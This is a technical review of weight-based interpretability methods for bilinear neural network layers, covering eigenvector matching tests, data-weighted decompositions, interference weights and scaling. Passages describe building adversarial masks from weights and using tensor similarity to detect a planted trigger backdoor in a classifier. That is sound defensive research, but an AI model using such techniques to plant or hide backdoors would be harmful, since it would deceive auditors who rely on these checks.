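Any comparison of individual directions has to take chance into account. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.044 for d = 512. But a matching test looks for the best of many candidates. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives how the most extreme angles among many random directions behave. To leading order, the best of N random directions has a cosine of

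√(2 ln N / d)

with any fixed direction. For N = 2,048 and d = 512, this is about 0.17. The exact average is slightly lower, about 0.15, or 0.16 if we ignore signs. If we try all 512 eigenvectors of a matrix against the 2,048 directions and report the best of the million or so pairs, the formula gives 0.23.

A fair test could go as follows.

1. Choose a layer and train two SAEs on its input from different random starting points. (The output SAE won't do, because eigenvectors are directions in the input.)
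2. Compute the weight-derived directions without using either SAE. For example, take the top two eigenvectors for each of 100 words, or for each of the main HOSVD output directions. Fix the list before looking at any matches.
3. For each direction, record the highest absolute cosine with any SAE direction. The absolute value is necessary because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. Do this separately for encoder and decoder directions.
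4. Repeat step 3 with random directions, both uniform ones and ones drawn with the same covariance as the layer's input.
5. Repeat it again after applying a random rotation to the top eigenvectors for each output, within the subspace they span.
6. Repeat it with the second SAE's directions in place of the weight-derived ones.
7. For the pairs that match, remove each direction from the layer's input in turn and check that the output changes in the same way.

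The random directions need the right covariance because real activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions. If the SAE directions and the candidates were both confined to the same 30 dimensions, the best of 2,048 random matches would almost always exceed 0.5. The rotation in step 5 keeps the subspace and scrambles only the individual directions. If the score stays the same after the rotation, the candidates lie in the right subspace but not along the right axes. The second SAE sets a realistic upper target, because there is little reason to expect the candidates to match an SAE better than another SAE does.

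Studies that compare SAEs with each other count matches in several ways. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, mainly 0.7, and prefers to count only pairs in which each direction is the other's best match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions lead to the same pairing and both cosines exceed 0.7. Strict one-to-one pairing may make little difference, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that it selected almost the same features as taking the best match for each. That result was for two SAEs, though, and the circle example shows that matching can behave differently when the two lists are of different kinds.

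A threshold of 0.7 is far above chance in 512 dimensions, but it is too lenient for eigenvectors. The eigenvectors of x₁x₂ have a cosine of 0.707 with both x₁ and x₂, so each would count as a match for either feature even though it mixes the two. The problem is worse when features overlap, as in the earlier example of two features 60 degrees apart, where the top eigenvector has a cosine of 0.87 with each. One should therefore also report the second-best match, because a direction with a cosine of 0.87 to two different features is probably a mixture of them.

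The test should mainly check how many eigenvectors match an SAE feature, because a low share would be evidence against the method. A low share of SAE features matching an eigenvector would not be. An input SAE lists everything present in the activations, including features that only later layers use, so many of its features should have no counterpart in one layer's weights.

The last step guards against matches that are close in angle but different in effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, as well as how many have a high decoder cosine. In DINOv2, an image model, a larger share of pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6.

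The overlap between two subspaces should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of two r-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is ‖UᵀV‖²/r, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of r/d. In 512 dimensions, that is about 0.01 for r = 5 but 0.5 for r = 256. The 2,048 SAE directions normally span the whole space, so comparing their span with another subspace is uninformative. The comparison is useful for small groups of directions, such as the top two eigenvectors for one output feature and the few input features that interact most strongly to produce it.

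### No published test on a bilinear language model

Nobody appears to have published a matching test of this kind for the bilinear layers of a language model. Pearce and colleagues measured prediction, and their cosine plot covers only one hand-picked circuit.

The closest work concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words it draws on. A head scores a pair of words as rᵀΩs, where r and s are the two words' activation vectors and Ω is a matrix computed from the weights. This is again a sum of products of two inputs, and the singular vectors of Ω have the same role as eigenvectors in a bilinear layer. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a small artificial model in which they could observe the features directly. In one run, the model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and they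 rewarded the head for attending to 20 particular pairs. After training, all 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors.

The main objection to eigenvectors, that they must be orthogonal, mattered less than one might expect. The features that the head used became orthogonal to the others during training, because this reduced interference. However, the head had enough dimensions for all the pairs it needed. When there were more pairs than dimensions, some features had to share dimensions, but most singular vectors still aligned with features.

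Franco and colleagues also proved that, for a single pair, each singular vector points along the feature multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that describes how the features overlap. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, this is the direction of the feature itself. In general, the head reads along a direction that avoids interference, which may differ from the direction in which the feature is written. The same may hold for bilinear layers, which would be a reason to compare eigenvectors with encoder as well as decoder directions.

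In real language models, Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment and left direct examination of the features out of scope. If singular vectors match features, a head's preference for one word over others should come from only a few singular vectors. In Pythia-160M, one to four were typically enough for the heads they examined, on a task that requires picking out the right name in a sentence. This sparsity disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors, so it depended on the particular directions and not just on the sizes of the singular values. The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, which truncation by size would have discarded.

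## Testing whether real inputs activate the directions

A direction's eigenvalue is the layer's response to an input of length 1 along that direction. It doesn't depend on how often real inputs have a component along the direction or how large that component is. A direction can therefore rank first in a decomposition of the weights and still have almost no effect on the layer's output on real data.

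### Eigenvalue and contribution

On one input x, a direction v with eigenvalue λ contributes λ(vᵀx)² to the output. Its mean contribution over the inputs that the layer receives is

λ · E[(vᵀx)²] = λ · vᵀΣv, where Σ = E[xxᵀ]

Σ is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs, and its entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. Suppose, for example, that Q = diag(10, 0.5), x₁² averages 0.001, and x₂² averages 1.

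| Direction | Eigenvalue | Second moment | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The eigenvalue of x₁ is 20 times larger, but its mean contribution is 50 times smaller. If we kept only the top eigenvector, we would lose 98% of the average output.

Such differences are common in image data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 86 of the 784 principal components of the MNIST digits hold 90% of the variance. The other 698 share the remaining 10%, so their average variance is about 73 times smaller than that of the first 86. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 dimensions, 98 components hold 90%.

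The mean can also be misleading. If the second moment of x₁ is 0.001, x₁ could be about 0.03 in size on every input and never matter, or it could be 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest. In the second case, x₁ contributes 10 on those rare inputs, 20 times the usual contribution of x₂. A direction that contributes the same large amount on every input has a high mean but doesn't help tell inputs apart.

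A basic test of whether a direction is on-distribution therefore has five steps.

1. Run a few thousand typical inputs through the network and record the vectors x that reach the layer.
2. Compute (vᵀx)² for each direction v and each x.
3. Divide the average by the trace of Σ over d, which is the average second moment of a random direction. A ratio far below 1 means that the data barely use v.
4. Look at the spread and the largest values of λ(vᵀx)², to catch directions that matter only on rare inputs.
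5. Subtract λ(vᵀx)² from the output and measure how much the network's loss changes.

### How unused directions keep their weight

One might expect training to remove weights that do nothing. To see why it often doesn't, consider a hidden unit that computes (lᵀx)(rᵀx), and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's value. The gradients for its two weight vectors on one input are

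∂loss/∂l = g(rᵀx)x and ∂loss/∂r = g(lᵀx)x

Each update to l and r is a multiple of the training input x, so the sum of the updates lies in the span of the training inputs. If v is orthogonal to every training input, vᵀl and vᵀr keep their random initial values throughout training.

These leftovers can distort the directions we read. Suppose x₂ is 0 in all the training data and the layer has to learn y = x₁². It has one hidden unit that starts with l = r = (0.5, 0.7), and its output weight is fixed at 1. Training raises the first entry to 1 and leaves the second alone, so l = r = (1, 0.7). The layer is now perfect on its data, but its interaction matrix is

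Q = [[1, 0.7], [0.7, 0.49]]

The only nonzero eigenvalue is 1.49, and its eigenvector lies 35 degrees from the x₁ axis. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the layer detects a mixture of x₁ and x₂, but nearly a third of the eigenvalue comes from a weight that training never changed.

Weight decay shrinks such leftovers by multiplying every weight by a factor slightly below 1 at each step, but this can take a long time. In their later study, Pearce and colleagues trained MNIST networks for 20 to 100 epochs, or about 600 to 3,000 steps, with a batch size of 2,048, a weight decay of 1.0 and a learning rate that fell from 0.001 to zero. A weight that received no gradient would keep about 74% of its initial value after the shortest run and 22% after the longest.

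Melamed and colleagues proved what these leftovers do in a two-layer ReLU network whose training data lie in a subspace. They trained only the first layer, with ordinary gradient descent. Let d be the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number that the data do not use, and k/m the fraction of hidden units that are active on a given input. With high probability, the gradient of the output along the unused dimensions has a length of at least

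√(kℓ / 2md)

This is about 0.47 when half of the units are active and 698 of the 784 dimensions are unused, however long training lasts. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing their squared size reduces the effect. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) similarly concludes that random initialization makes networks more fragile when the initial weights are large.

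The theorem doesn't cover bilinear layers, though its argument about gradients applies to them directly. It also requires plain gradient descent, whereas Pearce and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately. A pixel that is always dark still produces no update, but a direction that combines several pixels can receive one even if no input activates it. AdamW also takes relatively large steps for weights whose gradients are usually zero, so it may overemphasize pixels that are lit in only a few images.

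In a language model's hidden layers, the inputs normally span the whole space, so every direction is used at least a little. But the gradient along a weakly used direction is small, so plain gradient descent adjusts the weights slowly along that direction.

### Edge pixels and training noise

Pictures of MNIST eigenvectors show the problem. Digits sit in the middle of the image, so pixels near the edge are rarely lit. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that networks trained without regularisation had eigenvectors with large values around the edge and fine-grained noise throughout. They suspected that the large edge values came from overfitting to a few unusual images. If so, training on too few examples produced the edge values, and only the fine-grained noise would be left over from the random initialisation.

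The effects of the two remedies fit this explanation. Weight decay reduced the fine-grained noise, as expected if that noise was left over from initialisation. Adding Gaussian noise to the input of every layer during training removed the edge values as well. It also raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%, which suggests that the edge weights slightly reduced accuracy on new images. Using both remedies gave the same accuracy as using neither, so networks with the same test accuracy can have very different eigenvectors.

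To see why noise helps, add an independent Gaussian number with variance σ² to each entry of x. The variance of the layer's output is then

4σ²‖Qx‖² + 2σ⁴‖Q‖²

The last term includes every entry of Q, whether or not the data use it. In the example with Q = diag(10, 0.5), let x = (0, 1) and σ² = 0.1. The output is 0.5 without noise, and adding noise gives it a standard deviation of about 1.45, with 95% of the variance coming from x₁. Because the noise makes a large weight on an unused input raise the loss, training reduces that weight.

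The later study compared other ways of regularising the network. Neither adding noise to the activations inside the network nor dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a measurable effect. Shifting, rotating or blurring the digits made the patches at the edge smoother but didn't remove them. Perlin noise, which varies smoothly across the image, worked worst of the kinds of input noise tested. These failures make sense if the noise has to reach all the unused directions. Noise inside the network leaves the input's dark pixels dark, and smooth noise covers few of the fine-grained patterns that pixels can form.

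The effect of noise on the eigenvalues is less clear. According to the paper's main text, more noise lowers the rank of the spectrum, but the measurements in its appendix show that noise increases the number of important eigenvalues and weight decay reduces it. The appendix also reports that weight decay had little effect on the top eigenvectors. Weight decay therefore leaves fewer directions to inspect, and input noise makes the directions more likely to be relevant to real images.

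### Masks that mislead the classifier

Weights along directions that real inputs don't activate can still determine the output if someone supplies the right input. Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a fixed pattern, called a mask, to every image to make an MNIST classifier classify the image as a chosen digit. They computed each mask from the weights, without running the network or optimising anything.

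The obvious mask for a 3 would be the top eigenvector for 3. But the eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so that mask would raise other scores too. They therefore took a set of top positive eigenvectors and looked for a mask mᵢ that activates only one of them:

vᵢᵀmᵢ = 1 and vⱼᵀmᵢ = 0 for every other j

The rows of the pseudoinverse of the matrix of eigenvectors satisfy these equations. For v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart, the mask for v₁ is about (1, −0.58), 30 degrees away from v₁. This angle grows as the eigenvectors overlap more. If their cosine is 0.9, the mask is 64 degrees away from v₁ and more than twice as long as v₁.

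The first test used a network trained with input noise. The eigenvector resembled a 3, but the mask computed from it did not. Adding the mask lowered accuracy much more than adding the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and the network classified more of the images as a 3. This network's eigenvectors are on-distribution, since real 3s activate them. The masks show that other inputs activate them too, including some that a person wouldn't call a 3. The picture of an eigenvector shows one input that activates it, so a strong activation doesn't imply that the input resembles the picture.

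For the second test, they trained a network without noise and restricted the mask to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. This mask also misled the classifier more than a random one did. The weights on these pixels have almost no role in classifying ordinary digits, but they can change the answer when the pixels are active. An activation-based method would probably miss these weights because it would have so few examples to work from.

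Melamed and colleagues prove that a mask can work even if it uses only directions that are absent from all the training data. To lower a ReLU network's output, they take the part of each hidden unit's weight vector that lies in these unused directions. They add these parts for units with negative output weights and subtract them for units with positive ones. The resulting single pattern, when scaled up, flips the sign of the output for many inputs. The proof requires far more unused dimensions than hidden units. Even if MNIST lay exactly in 86 dimensions, this condition would allow only three hidden units, so the theorem explains the mechanism but doesn't cover classifiers of realistic size.

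### Weighting the decomposition by the data

If we know Σ, we can correct the ranking before factoring. Let Σ^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and rewrite the input as x = Σ^½z. The entries of z are uncorrelated and have a second moment of 1. Substituting gives

xᵀQx = zᵀ(Σ^½QΣ^½)z

We then find the eigenvalues μᵢ and eigenvectors wᵢ of Σ^½QΣ^½ instead of those of Q. Since (wᵢᵀz)² averages 1 for every i, direction i contributes μᵢ on average. In the first example, Σ^½QΣ^½ = diag(0.01, 0.5), so x₂ now ranks first.

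Weighting also helps with x₁x₂, whose unweighted eigenvalues, +½ and −½, are equal in size and so can't be used to choose which eigenvector to keep. Suppose both inputs have a second moment of 1 and the average of x₁x₂ is 0.9. The eigenvectors are still the sum and the difference of the inputs, but their weighted eigenvalues are 0.95 and −0.05. The two inputs are usually almost equal, so their difference is small and we can drop it without changing the output much.

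Direction i has activation aᵢᵀx on input x, where aᵢ = Σ^(−½)wᵢ. The vectors aᵢ are usually not orthogonal, but their activations are uncorrelated. They can look noisy when displayed as images, because Σ^(−½) amplifies the directions in which the data vary least. It is better to display Σ^½wᵢ, which equals the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its activation.

The same correction works for the other decompositions. If we replace L with LΣ^½ and R with RΣ^½, we get a layer tensor in terms of z, and we can factor it with HOSVD, CP or LL1 as before.

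Estimating Σ takes one pass over a small sample of inputs, with no labels or training. For a layer with 512 inputs, about 50,000 samples are enough to estimate the second moment of every direction to within roughly 20%, if the inputs are close to Gaussian. The language model SAEs of Pearce and colleagues needed about 150 million samples. Rarely active directions are harder to estimate, because a direction active on one input in a thousand appears only about ten times in a sample of 10,000. With fewer than 512 samples, some of the layer's directions would appear completely unused just because the sample was too small.

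In exchange, we give up the claim about every possible input. If x₁ is always 0 in the sample, the weighted matrix becomes diag(0, 0.5). The layer still outputs 10 for the input (1, 0), but the weighted decomposition doesn't show this. It would miss a backdoor in the same way. One compromise is to use Σ + εI, the second-moment matrix after adding noise of variance ε to the inputs, so that no direction vanishes completely. Another is to compute both rankings. Directions near the top of the unweighted list and near the bottom of the weighted one are either leftovers from training or responses to unusual inputs, and both are worth checking in a safety audit.

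### Tensor similarity and the backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make the opposite choice in tensor similarity, the weight-based measure from May 2026 that detected a backdoor in a house-number classifier. It compares two networks over all Gaussian inputs instead of real ones. For two bilinear layers without biases, with interaction matrices Aₖ and Bₖ, it starts from

E[yᴬ · yᴮ] = Σₖ (2⟨Aₖ, Bₖ⟩ + tr Aₖ · tr Bₖ)

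The left side is the inner product of the two layers' outputs, averaged over inputs whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1. We can compute the right side from the weights alone. The formula holds because the average of xᵢxⱼxₚx_q over these inputs equals the number of ways to split the four indices into two pairs of equal indices. Of the three pairings, one gives the product of traces and the other two each give ⟨Aₖ, Bₖ⟩. Dividing by each layer's norm under this inner product gives a similarity between −1 and 1, which equals 1 only if the layers compute the same function up to a positive factor.

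The result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. The layer 10x₁² + 0.5x₂² and a copy without the first term have a tensor similarity of about 0.38, which assumes standard Gaussian inputs. If the Gaussian inputs instead have the second moments from the first example, 0.001 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the similarity rises to 0.9998, because the missing term rarely adds much to the output.

The first question is the useful one in the backdoor experiment. After backdoor training, the one-layer classifier labelled 96% of images with a black diamond in the corner as 9, and its accuracy on clean test images was 81%. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved copies of the network before and after they inserted the backdoor. To summarise each similarity measure, they took the average similarity between copies from the same phase and subtracted the average similarity between copies from different phases.

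| Measure | Difference between phases | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 | Clean images |
| Cosine of the raw weight matrices | 0.15 | Weights only |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 | Weights only |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 | Weights and the class to check |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 | The trigger |

The change barely shows on clean images, and the measure that shows it best requires the trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. Tensor similarity shows the change better than clean images do, but less well than the measure that uses the trigger. A defender wouldn't need to know in advance to look at the digit 9, because they could check all ten classes, but they would need an earlier copy of the network that is known to be clean. Ordinary further training also changes a network, but a companion experiment suggests that this is not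 the main cause. In that experiment, an extra stage of training on unchanged data left the digit 9's slice of the tensor close to its previous state.

A change in the response to 9 isn't enough to identify the trigger, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their experiments support detection better than attribution. A natural next step would be to subtract the old interaction matrix for 9 from the new one and decompose the difference. If one of the top eigenvectors had a small second moment on clean images, plotting it as an image might show the diamond.

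They also tested how well tensor similarity predicts agreement on inputs that aren't Gaussian. They trained small bilinear layers to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers, using nine distributions of numbers. The correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9 for eight of them. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. They say this is because the last position is never the answer, so many weights don't influence the result. The scale of the inputs may also contribute. The square of the last number is always 100, while the squares of the others average 1, so a few weights dominate the real outputs, but tensor similarity doesn't emphasize those weights.

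This problem is worse for language models. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that most of the measured difference between two language models would come from their behaviour on random strings, which nobody cares about. Logan Riggs, a senior author of the paper, replied that sensitivity to random strings is an advantage, and that anyone who prefers a particular dataset can replace the standard weighting with that dataset's covariance.

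The right choice of inputs depends on the purpose. An attacker can send a model any string, so an auditor looking for backdoors has good reason to include strange ones. For someone studying how a model writes English, strange strings would obscure the relevant behavior. However, Gaussian inputs are stranger than random strings. A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and almost no Gaussian vector matches any sequence of tokens. Tensor similarity therefore counts some differences that even an attacker could not trigger. Estimating Σ from random strings instead would cover unusual text but leave out inputs that no text can produce.

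Riggs's suggestion can also break the guarantee that two networks with a similarity of 1 compute the same function. That guarantee requires a weighting that is positive for every direction. If no input in the dataset has a component along some direction, two networks that differ only along that direction get a similarity of 1.

### Interference weights in language models

Researchers at Anthropic have studied how much of a language model's weight structure is irrelevant to real text, using the term "interference weights". *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) traces the problem to superposition. When the features of two layers overlap, so do the connections between them, and the calculated connection between two features is nonzero even if they are unrelated. By one of the paper's definitions, a connection is interference if removing it doesn't make the loss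 worse.

In Olah and colleagues' simplest model, which represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful connections were mostly larger than the interference. In a more realistic model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two overlapped in size, so no threshold on the weights could separate them. Among other corrections, they suggest multiplying each weight by how strongly its source feature is active on average. This is the same idea as ranking eigenvectors by contribution, and it also requires data. When they trained two of the simpler models from different random starts, only the useful connections matched, which suggests a check that requires only weights. They present all of this as preliminary.

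The first clear example in a trained language model came a year later. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and computed the roughly 331 million direct connections between its tokens, features and outputs. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output raised the score of "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, this connection can only make predictions worse. It persists because other parts of the model almost always outweigh its effect.

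Turner and colleagues measured each connection's effect on the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens. For connections from "IN", the median weight was about a third of the largest, but the median effect was a ten-thousandth of the largest. They then deleted connections, starting with those that had the least effect. Deleting 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss far more. Some large weights were still correct and useful, such as the largest ones for a Chinese-text feature, which connected it to the bytes that make up Chinese characters.

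This transformer used ReLU, and its connections are mostly linear, but the same reasoning applies to a layer tensor. Suppose a bilinear layer multiplies two orthogonal features f₁ and f₂, so that Q = ½(f₁f₂ᵀ + f₂f₁ᵀ), and a third feature f₃ has a cosine of 0.3 with both. Then

f₁ᵀQf₂ = 0.5 and f₁ᵀQf₃ = 0.15

The second interaction is only a side effect of the overlap. If f₁ and f₃ never occur together, it has no effect on real data. Weighting by Σ can't fully remove it, because both directions may be strongly active, but on different inputs. An interaction can thus be off-distribution even if each of its directions is on-distribution, so to detect it we have to check how often the two features are active at the same time.

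Pearce and colleagues may have seen this in the one-layer story model from their earlier paper. When they read off which words the bilinear layer predicts from the current word alone, some strange pairs had high values. They thought noise or the low rank of the interaction matrices might be responsible, but left the question open. Other large coefficients in the same model made sense. For predicting a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest interactions involving one attention head paired a verb such as "say" or "shout" with a comma or a colon.

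Researchers disagree about whether interference matters for safety. Olah and colleagues think it can probably be ignored when studying a model's goals, though they say this needs serious scrutiny. They also mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples. If so, anyone concerned with attacks has to keep those weights. In a random sample of connections from the tiny transformer, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, and Turner and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of connections would remain to be interpreted after the interference weights were removed.

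## How the methods scale to larger models

The largest language models in regular use have hundreds or thousands of times more parameters than the ones in these experiments. Factoring their much bigger layers is the easiest part of applying the methods to them. The layers must also be polynomials, and researchers must interpret the directions that the factoring produces.

### Memory and time at width 4,096

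A layer as wide as those of LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 14,336 hidden units. At four bytes per number, its full layer tensor takes about 275 GB, and the tensors for a model with 32 such layers would take 8.8 TB. The three weight matrices that generate the tensor take 0.7 GB per layer, so a method's memory use depends mainly on whether it builds the tensor.

| Method | Largest array it needs | Memory |
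|---|---|---|
| Eigendecomposition for one output direction | Interaction matrix, 17 million entries | 67 MB |
| HOSVD output directions, using the factored Gram formula | Hidden units by hidden units | 0.8 GB |
| CP by alternating least squares, with 14,336 terms | Hidden units by terms | 0.8 GB |
| ODT in its published form | Full layer tensor | 275 GB |
| Rewriting the tensor in terms of 65,536 input and 65,536 output SAE features | Feature tensor | 1.1 million GB |

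The whole feature tensor, which looks infeasible to compute in the last row, isn't needed. One can compute Lf and Rf once for every input feature f, then compute an entry only when both of its input features are active on some text.

Eigendecomposition takes little compute for one output direction, but a large model has many directions. Suppose each layer's output has an SAE with 65,536 features, or 16 per dimension, the ratio that Pearce and colleagues used when they varied the SAE's training time. Analysing every feature in 32 layers would take about 2.1 million eigendecompositions. At one second each, a single processor would finish in 24 days, and the work is easy to divide among processors. Storing all the eigenvectors would take about 141 TB, but storing only the top two for each feature would take 69 GB.

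If we want only the top few eigenvectors, we can skip the interaction matrix too. With s = Dᵀu, multiplying it by a vector v gives

Qv = ½[Lᵀ(s ⊙ Rv) + Rᵀ(s ⊙ Lv)]

which requires only the original weights. Iterative methods find the top eigenvectors from such products alone. The simplest of them, power iteration, multiplies a starting vector by Q again and again until its direction settles. It can fail on bilinear layers, because their largest eigenvalues often come in pairs of similar size and opposite sign. For x₁x₂, a vector that starts along the x₁ axis jumps to the x₂ axis and back forever. The Lanczos method handles this case because it searches for the most positive and most negative eigenvalues at the same time. A hundred products at width 4,096 take about a tenth of the arithmetic needed to build Q once.

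All of this applies to one layer at a time. Tracing directions back through many layers by repeated eigendecomposition still grows exponentially with depth.

### What giving up the activation function costs

Pearce and colleagues compared three kinds of feed-forward layer by training a six-layer transformer of about 30 million parameters on TinyStories with each. The layers were bilinear, ReGLU (a gated layer that uses ReLU) and SwiGLU, the most common gated layer in current open models.

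| Final loss (lower is better) | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but each training step took longer, so the advantage disappeared at equal training time. Pearce and colleagues saw the same pattern at the other sizes they tried. They caution that more efficient code could change the timing result.

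Abohwo and Mosen also found little difference on TinyStories, where four-layer transformers, each with one of five kinds of feed-forward layer, finished within 0.005 of each other. The gap was larger for two-layer image classifiers. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear network reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for SwiGLU.

In 2026, Logan Riggs trained four larger language models, each with about 500 million parameters, on web text. The models combined either SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers with either ordinary or polynomial attention. Riggs measured how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference, but the fully polynomial model needed about 4% more data.

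Several caveats apply. Polynomial attention added about 10% more parameters. It also ran more slowly because ordinary attention has highly optimised GPU code, and Riggs corrected for this by assuming that both take the same time per step. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the polynomial variants did much worse. Riggs suspects this is because the training code had been tuned for ordinary attention at exactly that size, but hasn't tested it. Riggs estimates that polynomial attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than ordinary attention.

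These experiments don't show how the performance gap between bilinear and gated layers changes in much larger models. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that it might grow. Gated layers are piecewise quadratic, which means that the gates divide the input space into regions and the layer computes a different quadratic polynomial in each. (This is exact for ReGLU and approximate for SwiGLU.) According to the paper, the error in approximating a function falls as 1/n³ for a gated layer with n parameters, compared with 1/n² for an ordinary MLP. A bilinear layer has only one region, so adding hidden units stops helping once it can represent every quadratic polynomial. Current layers are far below that size. By parameter count, a bilinear layer of width 4,096 would need at least 2.8 million hidden units to reach it, and LLaMA-3-8B, which has that width, uses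 14,336 per layer.

### Bilinear attention

A transformer with bilinear feed-forward layers is still not a polynomial, because its attention isn't. For each word, an attention head computes a score for every earlier word, exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, an operation called softmax. Bilinear attention multiplies two scores instead:

aₜₛ = (qₜ · kₛ)(q′ₜ · k′ₛ)

The vectors qₜ and q′ₜ are linear functions of the activations at word t, and kₛ, k′ₛ and vₛ are linear functions of those at word s. The head adds up the vectors aₜₛvₛ. Each score has degree 2 in the activations, so aₜₛ has degree 4 and the output has degree 5, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note. A bilinear feed-forward layer after the head doubles the degree to 10, so a stack of n such blocks computes polynomials of degree up to 10ⁿ.

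The weights aₜₛ can be negative and need not add up to 1. Riggs reports that they are also denser than softmax weights, so each word depends on more of the earlier words. An exact formula for attention may therefore contain more interactions to interpret.

Bilinear attention can be faster on long texts. A product of two dot products equals a single dot product of longer vectors, which contain all the pairwise products of entries. For example, let q = (1, 2), k = (3, 1), q′ = (0, 1) and k′ = (2, 4). The two scores are 5 and 4, and their product is 20. The longer vectors are (0, 1, 0, 2) and (6, 12, 2, 4), whose dot product is also 20. Because the longer vector for an earlier word doesn't depend on the current word, the model can keep a running total over the earlier words instead of comparing every pair. For heads with 128 dimensions, this takes less arithmetic once the text is longer than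 128² = 16,384 tokens. Softmax attention doesn't allow this shortcut, but Riggs points out that it can express a wider range of attention patterns.

### The status of normalisation

Normalisation is the other obstacle to an exact polynomial. The common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared entry. For a single bilinear layer without biases, this does little harm. The output along u becomes

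d · xᵀQx / ‖x‖²

where d is the width of the layer, and any learned scaling is absorbed into L and R. The eigenvectors of Q are as useful as before. They even have a simpler meaning, since the output now depends only on the direction of x and is largest when x lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

The methods become harder to apply when a model has several layers. A transformer adds each layer's output to the layer's input, and the divisor ‖x‖² changes their relative contributions from one input to the next, so no fixed tensor describes the sum exactly.

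Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoided this in their language model by normalising only once, just before the model computes its scores for the next word. They divided the activations for the whole text by one number, computed from the first token. This rescales all the scores equally, so it changes the predicted probabilities but not which word scores highest. Their model had only two layers, and deeper stacks of bilinear layers tend to need stronger normalisation. Riggs used RMSNorm and also normalised the vectors q and k, but acknowledges that normalising q and k leaves a small part of the model outside the polynomial framework.

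### Converting a SwiGLU model

Instead of training a polynomial model from scratch, one can try to convert an existing one. SwiGLU's activation function belongs to a family with an adjustable parameter β:

Swish_β(z) = z / (1 + e^(−βz))

SwiGLU has β = 1. At β = 0 the activation function is z/2, and absorbing the ½ into D leaves an ordinary bilinear layer. Lowering β from 1 to 0 during further training therefore gradually removes the gate's nonlinearity.

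Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B this way, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters already trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than for a copy that kept its gate and got the same extra training, which makes perplexity about 5% higher. The gap was still shrinking. The conversion used a single GPU and about 0.01% as much data as the original training. The experiment shows that, at least at this size, a bilinear layer doesn't require training from scratch, contrary to what Tarasov and colleagues write.

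It's less clear whether the converted model still computes what the original did. One can split the original activation function exactly into two parts:

Swish₁(z) = z/2 + (z/2) · tanh(z/2)

Conversion keeps the first part and deletes the second.

| z | −4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Swish₁(z) | −0.07 | −0.19 | 0.31 | 3.93 |
| Converted, z/2 | −2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |

Little changes when z is close to zero. But at z = −4, the original unit is almost off, while the converted one is as strong as at z = 4, with the opposite sign. The model has to relearn, in another form, any computation that relied on switching units off.

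In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues compared lowering β gradually with setting it to 0 at the start. Both versions reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens. The gradual schedule might have ended with a lower loss if it had preserved mechanisms that the sudden change destroyed. Later training may therefore rebuild much of what the model needs, and a rebuilt mechanism could differ from the original.

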